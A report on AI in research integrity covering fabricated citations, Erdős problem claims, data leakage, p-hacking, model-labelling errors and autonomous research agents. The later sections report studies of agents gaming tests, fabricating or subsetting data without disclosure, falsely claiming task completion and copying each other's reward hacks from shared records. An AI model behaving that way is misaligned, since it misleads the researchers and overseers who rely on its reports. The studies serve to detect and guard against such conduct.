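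The two audits agree on the trend but not on the amount. For the end of 2025, Topaz's figures imply that about 0.013% of the references his team checked were invented, roughly a twentieth of the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same archive. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number. This is a likely reason for the gap, since an invented reference may well have neither. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could also be too high if databases have become worse at covering the real works that people cite.

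Computing conferences have higher rates of fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers searched for the doubtful references by hand. They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or 2.6% of that year's total. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and at USENIX Security has at least two fabricated references.

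Only a tenth of the papers that Sakai's program flagged contained a fabricated reference, so an audit that skips the manual check can be badly wrong. In January 2026 Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. He repeated the work after a question from a reader, and withdrew the figure in November. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), he explains that his program had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space could join a valid DOI to the next word and make it fail. The program had also extracted no references from 16 of the papers. When he worked from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), none of which were among the 939 citations he had originally flagged.

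Language models are probably the main cause of the increase. Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in fields and papers whose prose showed more signs of AI writing. They also found that the rate was still rising in late 2025, although models had improved. But neither large audit can show where any single false reference came from. Topaz points out that paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who need publications, may also have contributed.

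### What happens when someone finds one

Existing checks miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the team works. Cost is little reason not to check, since Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each, although someone still has to look at what the program flags.

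Preprint servers and conferences have become stricter than most journals. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence", such as a fabricated reference, that they did not check a model's output. The ban applies to every listed author, and after it ends their papers must be accepted elsewhere before arXiv will take them, according to Economist Writing Every Day. Moderators have to verify the evidence before a ban, and authors can appeal, TechSpot reports. In 2026 the language-technology conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after its organizers confirmed by hand that the cited works did not exist. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

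Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, defends the ban in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. He argues that readers cannot trust anything in a paper if its authors did not check what the model wrote. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties. They argue that an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI, and that the referees accepted the paper for its contribution.

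Whatever its origin, a fabricated reference shows that the authors cited something they had not read. It is much weaker evidence that an experiment in the same paper was unsound. The case for rejecting a paper over fabricated references is strongest when the references are themselves the data, as in a systematic review, which combines the results of all the studies on a question. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that in that case US federal rules could treat an invented reference as misconduct.

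### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in letters and in more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them. The site lists a problem as open if Bloom does not know of a solution, but someone may have published one long ago. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were years old.

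In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. But the model had found the solutions in existing publications, as *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and it was later deleted.

GPT-5's search was still useful. A keyword search easily misses an old paper that solves a problem in different terminology or without mentioning Erdős, but a language model can recognize that it is the same problem. Finding such a paper can save a mathematician months of work on a problem that someone has already solved. Weil could truthfully have written that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems on Bloom's open list, which would still have been impressive. Calling the problems unsolved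 took credit from the mathematicians who had solved them. It also misled people about AI, because finding a proof in the literature is no evidence that a model can construct one.

People also make this mistake in good faith. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. Barreto admitted the error, said it was his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so a problem on such a list that turns out to be easy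 has quite likely been solved before.

### How OpenAI checked its unit-distance result

OpenAI was more careful with its next major claim about an Erdős problem. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any ε > 0 it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0.

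This time outside mathematicians examined the proof before OpenAI announced it on May 20. Nine of them wrote a companion paper, published the same day, with a simplified version of the argument and comments on its correctness and importance. One was Bloom, who had corrected Weil in October. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. Such experts can check whether a proof is correct, as a proof assistant can, but they can also tell whether anyone has found it before. Their comments were admiring but measured. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to his own question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the subject.

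OpenAI had still organized the review of its own result, and a journal's referees would have been more independent. But the company published the proof, so any mathematician could look for a mistake or an earlier source, and within weeks others had improved on the result.

### Ideas without a source

A missing reference is harder to detect than a fabricated one because there is nothing to look up. During training, a model learns arguments from many papers without reliably recording where each came from. When it later produces one of them, the user may mistake it for a new idea. Asking the model for the source isn't a reliable check, because without a search tool it may fabricate that reference too.

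Barreto's proof of Problem 333 shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has copied a result. The solution had been in print since 1977, so the model may have learned it, or a later account of it, in training. It may also have worked out the proof independently, as mathematicians sometimes do with forgotten results. If two proofs share odd notation or an unnecessary step, copying is the more likely explanation, but a shared standard argument is little evidence either way. The audits of fabricated references don't measure how often models reproduce ideas without credit, because they examine only the references that authors included.

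Little-known researchers probably lose the most credit. Zhao and colleagues found that when fabricated references on arXiv name real people, those people have published 68.8% more on average than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors. A model that tends to cite prominent researchers is unlikely to treat little-known ones more fairly when it gives no source.

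Missing sources also make errors harder to trace. Suppose a paper from 2015 contains a subtle mistake, and models reproduce its argument in ten new papers without citing it. When someone corrects the original, its citation record won't lead them to the new papers. Readers may also take the ten papers for independent confirmation, although all depend on the same faulty argument. People also leave out sources, because they forget where they got an idea or because it is common knowledge, but colleagues can at least ask them what they had been reading.

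### What to do before submitting

Authors can catch most of these faults themselves, in four steps.

1. **Open every cited work.** Go to the publisher's page or the preprint itself, and compare the title, authors and year as well as the identifier. A working link is not enough: İlter found two fabricated references that carried the correct arXiv number of a real paper but changed its title and authors. Repeat the check after the last AI-assisted edit, since that is how a false reference got into Topaz's commentary.
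2. **Confirm that it says what you claim.** Find the passage that supports the sentence, and check that it concerns the same population and conditions and is as confident as you are. If it only repeats someone else's finding, read and cite the original. Check that nobody has retracted it.
3. **Search for earlier solutions under other names.** Restate the result in older terminology and in the vocabulary of neighbouring fields, and look through later papers that cite the original problem. Ask an AI search tool to find a published solution, in a separate conversation from the one that produced the result. Then ask a specialist, who may remember a paper that no search finds.
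4. **State where you could not settle the attribution.** If a model suggested the main idea and you found no earlier source, say so, and list the databases and search terms you used and the date. A reader who knows of an earlier paper can then tell you, and you can correct the record.

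## Designing the study and analysing the data

After searching the literature, researchers decide what to measure, what to compare it with and how to analyse the results. Most mistakes at this stage predate language models, and much of the best evidence on them comes from ordinary machine learning, in which a program learns to make predictions from examples. AI makes each analysis quicker to run, so researchers now have many more chances to make the same mistakes.

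### Data leakage

To find out how well a model predicts, researchers train it on part of their data and test it on the rest. The test data represent future cases, so the model must not learn anything from them beforehand. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training and makes its measured accuracy too high.

The statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman demonstrate this in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They generated 5,000 random measurements for each of 50 samples and assigned half the samples to each of two classes. The measurements had nothing to do with the class labels, so no method could beat guessing, which is wrong 50% of the time. They then picked the 100 measurements that correlated best with the labels across all 50 samples. They divided the samples into groups only after this selection,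 then trained a simple classifier on all but one group and tested it on the group left out, taking each group in turn. The average error rate was 3%.

The mistake was picking the measurements before setting aside the test samples. Among 5,000 random measurements, about 100 will by chance have a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more with the labels, and the chance match includes the test samples. Picking the measurements again in each round of training, using only the training samples, brings the error rate back to about 50%.

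*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) groups such errors into three types. In the simplest, researchers do not keep the training and test data apart. Some have no test data, and others select measurements or fill in missing values using the whole dataset. In the second, the model's inputs include information it should not use, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. In the third, the test set does not represent the cases the claim is about. For example, a forecasting model may have been trained on data from after the test period, or scans of one patient may appear in both the training and test sets.

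The 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers, and by May 2024 the list on the project's website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that this is a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. But the rates of faults in the listed reviews vary widely, from 156 of 171 papers in one review of law to 18 of 122 in one of neuroimaging. People may also be more likely to audit fields they already distrust, so the list is a poor guide to how many machine-learning papers are wrong overall.

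Leakage can go unnoticed for years. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the leakage in it. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four studies which reported that complex models predict civil war better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and once it was removed, the complex models had no substantial advantage. The errors were in the code and the data, so nobody could have caught them by reading the papers.

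The basic safeguard is a locked test set. Researchers set the test data aside before anyone explores the rest, and use them only once, after settling every other choice. Each further use weakens the test. If a research agent tries 100 useless classifiers on 100 test cases with two equally likely outcomes, the best one will get about 62 right by luck. An agent with access to the files could also read the answers, so it is safer for someone else to hold the test data. A locked test set does not help if one of the measurements reveals the outcome, or if the test cases were unrepresentative from the start.

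For those faults, authors have to explain their choices. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 19 researchers from several disciplines, wrote the REFORMS checklist of 32 questions about a machine-learning study, from its goals and data to the limits of its claims. Authors must, for example, explain why each input is legitimate for the task. But they fill in the checklist themselves, and a referee can verify the answers only with the data and working code. Even careful answers can be wrong. Narayanan has had several reproducibility failures in his own applied work and expects more.

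### Weak baselines

Even with a clean test set, a new method can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a weak alternative. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews attempts to use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity vary over space and time. Conventional programs divide space into a grid and time into steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, and researchers hope that a trained model can give a good enough answer sooner.

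Of the 82 papers that compared machine learning with conventional methods on fluid-related equations, 76 reported that machine learning did better. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used a weak baseline, meaning they underestimated the conventional method. In their view, a fair comparison must use an efficient conventional method and match the two methods on either accuracy or running time.

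The first condition matters a lot because a conventional program's running time can rise steeply with resolution. Suppose the program works on a two-dimensional grid and can double its time step whenever the spacing between points doubles. A grid with an eighth as many points along each side then takes 1/512 of the work (8 × 8 × 8 = 512). If a trained model is only as accurate as the coarse grid, but researchers time it against the fine one, they will credit machine learning with a speed-up that the old program could have achieved on the coarse grid.

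McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger baselines, and the conventional method did better in seven. One model went from 24 times faster than the conventional method to 10 times slower. Another was still better, but its advantage fell from about 1,000-fold to sevenfold. They also looked at 60 papers on a technique that specialists know to be slower than conventional methods. Only 8% of these papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the papers that reported an advantage. Someone who reads only abstracts will therefore get a much more favourable impression than the experiments justify.

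The ten repeats were mostly of highly cited papers, not a random sample, and the review covers nothing after April 2023. Judging a baseline also takes expertise, although the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They recommend that authors justify their choice of baseline and consult a specialist, but admit that even specialists find it hard to predict which conventional method will be fastest on a given equation. Coding agents could help, since they can write and tune several conventional solvers in the time authors used to spend on one, but an author who wants the new method to win has little reason to ask for this.

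### How many positive findings are true

When testing a hypothesis took weeks, researchers had to be selective about which ones they tested. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. Within minutes the agent had compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). But even a dataset with only eleven variables has 55 pairs, and 55 independent tests on pure noise have a 65% chance of producing at least one p-value as low as 0.019.

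Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out what share of positive findings are true. Let R be the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those that researchers test. Let α be the chance that a false hypothesis gives a significant result, and β the chance that the test misses a true one. The power of the test, 1 − β, is then its chance of detecting a real effect, and

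share of positive findings that are true = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

If R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is 0.25, then 200 of every 1,000 hypotheses are true. With a power of 0.8 and the usual α of 0.05, tests detect 160 of them and give 40 false positives from the other 800, so 80% of the positive findings are true. If researchers instead test whatever a database happens to contain, and R is only 0.02, the share falls to 24%, even though power and α are unchanged.

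Ioannidis adds two complications. One is bias, the proportion u of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for instance because they tried other analyses until one worked. The other is competition. If ten teams test the same hypothesis and readers hear only that somebody found an effect, the finding means less. His formulas give the following shares:

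| | R = 0.25 | R = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One unbiased study | 80% | 24% |
| One study with u = 0.1 | 59% | 10% |
| At least one positive result from ten unbiased studies | 38% | 5% |

AI probably raises u, because trying another analysis takes so little effort. It could raise or lower R. An agent that tests every pair of variables lowers R, but one that first reads the literature and rules out implausible ideas could raise it.

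In a reply with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they object that the argument for "most" is partly circular, because Ioannidis's model does not allow any study to provide more than modest evidence. The basic formula, for instance, treats a p-value of 0.04 and one of 0.00001 alike. Nobody knows R for a real field, either. The formula is therefore useful for explaining what makes findings less reliable, but much less useful for estimating how many published findings are false.

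### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data, which now cover more than 700 variables, and free software packages do much of the extraction. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that found 341 NHANES papers linking one factor to one health condition. Researchers published about 4 of these a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

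Depression was the most commonly studied condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant link to a factor such as vitamin D, blood cadmium or dental health. None corrected for the tests that others were running on the same data. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant. Two links with p = 0.008 did not, because the threshold at that point in the list was about 0.007.

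This result depends heavily on the choice of correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg method would have kept all 28, since every p-value was below 0.05. The stricter method here amounts to assuming that researchers ran about 110 tests and published the 28 that were significant. With 700 variables available, that is quite plausible, but nobody counted the unpublished tests.

Suchak and colleagues also found that authors often used only some of the available years. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, 10 left out data without a good explanation. Two of them studied the measure's link to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020. There may be innocent reasons for such choices, but picking the years after seeing the results is an easy way to get a low p-value.

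It is unclear how much of the surge is due to AI. The surge began in 2022, and ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November that year, so chatbots cannot have started it. Authors based in China wrote 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024, compared with 2 of the 25 before, although the software was available everywhere. That points to career incentives and paper mills. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* explains that NHANES appeals to such businesses because the data are real, free and highly respected, so a paper based on them is instantly credible.

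The problem extends beyond NHANES. Suchak and colleagues mention a similar surge of papers on Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genetic differences to study causes of disease. Later in 2025, Matt Spick, a member of that team, and others reported surges in papers using other open health datasets, including the Global Burden of Disease study. Byrne and Stender (2025) note in *More science friction for less science fiction* that such manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals.

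Preregistration is the usual remedy for selective analysis, but it works badly for data that anyone can download, because a researcher can run the analysis first and register the successful version afterwards. Suchak and colleagues propose that data providers issue account numbers that papers must cite, much as UK Biobank requires researchers to apply for access. This would make misuse easier to trace but the data less open. A better test, where possible, is to register a finding from existing NHANES data and then check it in the next survey cycle, which will have new participants.

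### Agents that choose the analysis

Even a sensible hypothesis leaves many decisions open, such as whom to include and what to control for. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents analysed survey data to find out whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Some received a paragraph favourable to immigration, and others an unfavourable one. The team told them all to be rigorous but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given opposite views tended to report opposite effects, and the gap between them was 72% of the gap among human researchers who had used the same data. A smaller gap remained after the team scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection to attitudes.

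The two groups of agents got almost the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. For example, one agent interpreted a negative association as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. Another, with the opposite view, attributed a nearly identical result to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both choices are defensible, so a referee has little to object to. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, with three experts for each. In 31 of the reports, a majority of the three found no major error, although the experts often disagreed. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

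In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no link. Both agents used NHANES data from 2017–2018. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported no evidence of a link (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they appear to, because the second agent's margin of error, converted to the same units, runs from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen a less precise analysis, which is an easy way to hide an effect.

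Agents sometimes refuse such requests. In 2026 Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on the data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. Miao and colleagues, summarizing this and a similar study, write that suitable prompts can still get agents to inflate their estimates, while hinting at the desired direction has a modest effect. Refusals help prevent crude cheating, but they do little about problems like those in the immigration experiment, where nobody asked for anything improper.

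*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates mistakes that an analyst makes under pressure from those caused by a lack of ability, and agents make both kinds. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that agents often wrote code that ran correctly but used a test whose assumptions did not fit the data, so the p-value was invalid. Training on problems with verified answers substantially reduced these errors. Agents do fairly well when someone else has chosen the method. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analyses of 48 social science papers, and more than 85% of the estimates had the same sign as the originals. Most of the wrong estimates arose because the papers had not fully described their methods.

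The low price of an analysis also makes a new safeguard possible. Miao and colleagues have many agents with different views analyse the same data, and a separate model discards analyses with major errors. A published result's m-value is roughly the share of the remaining analyses that are at least as extreme, in either direction. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the analyses ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The whole exercise cost about $100. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked analyses at random.

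An unusual result can still be correct. If most analysts overlook an important source of bias, the one who deals with it properly will get a low m-value. The measure also depends on the agents and the views they are given, although the ranking of results hardly changed when the team switched from Claude to an OpenAI model. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) warns that nuance may be lost when readers have to interpret a large collection of analyses. For new experiments, it is still better to preregister one well-reasoned analysis and use the agents to look for ways it could fail.

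### Language models as measuring instruments

Social scientists often sort thousands of texts, for example to count how many posts express hostility towards a group. Language models now do much of this work, which student assistants used to do. Researchers usually check that the model's labels match people's labels most of the time, but a model that passes this check can still produce a false finding.

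Suppose that 20% of the posts in each of two groups are hostile, and that a model correctly flags 95% of the hostile ones. It also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless posts in the first group and 8% in the second, perhaps because the second group uses more slang. The model is right about 95% of the time overall, but it labels 21.4% of the first group's posts as hostile and 25.4% of the second group's. With 1,000 posts from each group, that difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035) even though hostile posts are equally common in both, and a larger sample would tend to lower the p-value without correcting the error.

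In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 models label data for 37 tasks from 21 datasets, using several prompts for each task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and human ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, with equal weight given to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Missed effects were more common than false ones. By choosing a convenient model and prompt, a dishonest researcher could have found a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects.

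These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. The study also counts any change in significance as a wrong conclusion, even a p-value moving from 0.049 to 0.051. Errors were most common close to the 0.05 threshold, where a second team of human labellers would also have changed some results. But better models are only a partial solution, because a model's accuracy explained little of the variation in risk, and the wording of the prompt explained even less.

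The main safeguard is a validation sample. People who do not know the hypothesis label a random selection of texts from each group, and researchers use the disagreements to correct the model's totals. In the example above, the sample would show that the model overcounts hostile posts by about 1.4 percentage points in the first group and 5.4 in the second. Subtracting these figures removes the false difference. But the correction is an estimate. With 200 human labels per group, the corrected difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a real difference of 4 points would probably go undetected. If researchers used only the human labels, the margin would be about 8 points.

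Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. Correction methods brought false positives down to the normal rate but could increase the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model, false positives were around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them. Someone announcing a new effect may therefore do better with a small set of human labels than with a huge set from a model.

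An ordinary preregistration would not stop a researcher from trying out prompts before registering, because the model is already available. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the prompt, settings and analysis, then running them on the first suitable model released later. They tested this on questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). In another, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day was lower in calories about half the time. When a prompt or setting produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

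The figure for the diaries is less impressive than it sounds. The test used 100 pairs of days and counted a result of 53% or more as a false effect. If the answers had been coin tosses, about 69% of such effects would still have vanished on the next model. The procedure is therefore good at removing chance results, which a researcher who keeps trying prompts will often find. It does not replace the human labels, because it cannot remove a bias that the old and new models share.

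### Survey answers from models

Some researchers have a model answer surveys in place of people. They give it a person's details, such as age, income and party, and ask how that person would respond. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3's answers could match patterns in US election surveys quite closely. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's average answers were close to those of real Americans, but the answers varied too little, and the relationships between variables often differed from those in the real survey. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and so did repeating the same prompt a few months later.

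Simulated respondents can help researchers find confusing questions before a survey goes out. To use them as evidence about people, researchers need to compare their answers with real ones. This is hardest for new questions, where a simulation would save the most money. It is easier for familiar questions, but those may have been in a model's training data, so a good match on last year's election is weak evidence that the model can predict opinions on something that happened last week.

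AI-generated answers can also get into surveys of people. In a small 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of the online workers had used a language model for a summarizing task. Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI respondent he built passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless participants and bots. His result shows that such fraud is feasible, but it doesn't measure how common it is.

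A few fake respondents distort a survey most when it measures something rare. If 1% of people have taken a drug, and 5% of respondents are programs that always say yes, the survey will show almost 6%. Recruiting people by post or in person makes this kind of fraud harder, but it costs much more and does not stop a real participant from pasting the questions into a chatbot. Researchers can also compare some answers with official records, for example by asking whether respondents have a driving licence. A large discrepancy is a warning, but programs that imitate the population well enough will pass this test.

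## Letting an AI agent run the experiments

Once an agent can design a study and analyse the data, a researcher can let it run the whole project. A research agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. After the user describes a goal, the model plans the work and writes code, the program runs it, and the model reads the output and decides what to change. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes such a loop for redoing published analyses, in which the system feeds error messages and mismatched results back to the model for revision. When the results look good enough, the model writes the paper.

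In every round, the agent can go wrong in a way that the finished paper will not show. It may plan the experiment around an easy dataset. If its code fails on the real data, it may make up data so that the program runs. If a curve doesn't match the prediction, it can look for the bug or adjust a number until the curve fits, and either will end the loop. It may try twenty versions and write up one, or report only the measure on which its method looks best. People do all of this too, but they work more slowly and a colleague may notice, whereas an agent can do hundreds of runs overnight with nobody watching.

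### Planted tests

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such faults in two open-source systems that take a project from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle that no model could have seen in training. A hidden rule separates valid strings of coloured shapes from invalid ones, and the system has to develop a program that tells them apart.

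In the first test, each system could choose four of 20 datasets, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. Each name was listed with the best score so far, which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it saw no scores.

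For the second test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data. Even a program that applied the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant something was wrong. Neither system had looked at the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had sometimes used only part of the data or generated its own, and the papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose it either time.

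The third test let the systems choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the planted errors had lowered the scores on one of them. Neither system systematically favored the measure with the better scores. When the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which its scores were worse. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

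The last test found the most serious fault. Both systems have a step that compares experiments and picks the best one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments, then reversed their test scores so that the experiment with the worst results in training and validation (the trial runs before the final test) had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that experiment before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. When a system picks an experiment for its high test score, that score no longer measures how well the method works. Developers could fix this by hiding the test scores from the selection step.

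Luo and colleagues then had another language model audit projects for the four faults. They added some faults by hand so that half the projects were faulty and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% with the logs and code as well (80% for data leakage). Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require logs and code for AI-generated papers. But even with these, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct, so a person would still have to check each one.

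### What newer agents do

The models in those systems are now old. In 2026, how often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead gave agents AI research problems on which honest progress was possible, and its auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models. The auditor was a language model, and people reviewed only what it flagged, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed. Jaffe and Sherburn had also designed the tasks to leave little room for cheating.

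An agent has the most reason to cheat when it can't succeed honestly. In research, this happens when it is asked to demonstrate an effect that doesn't exist, and the person assigning the project usually doesn't know that the effect doesn't exist. Asking an agent to demonstrate an effect is therefore riskier than asking it whether there is one.

Agents also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code specially to produce the expected answer, which the instructions forbade. Agents running one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Among agents in teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with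 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

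The record probably acted as permission to cheat and also showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not. Many agents copied even a cheat that had been rejected, which suggests that they were using the record to learn the method. Permission also mattered. Among agents that had not seen any cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions said that code passing the tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

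Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Handing the work to a fresh agent also helps. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary research. But teams of research agents often do share a record of what has scored well.

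### Skill at choosing experiments

Agents that need watching can still be good researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. Each model they tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second agent always wrote and ran the code. The models worked on eight AI research problems, with a limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip for each. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and compared the models with the best expert on each problem.

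Their measure is the expert's computing time divided by the model's. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a given score and the model needs 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the results varied greatly from problem to problem. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

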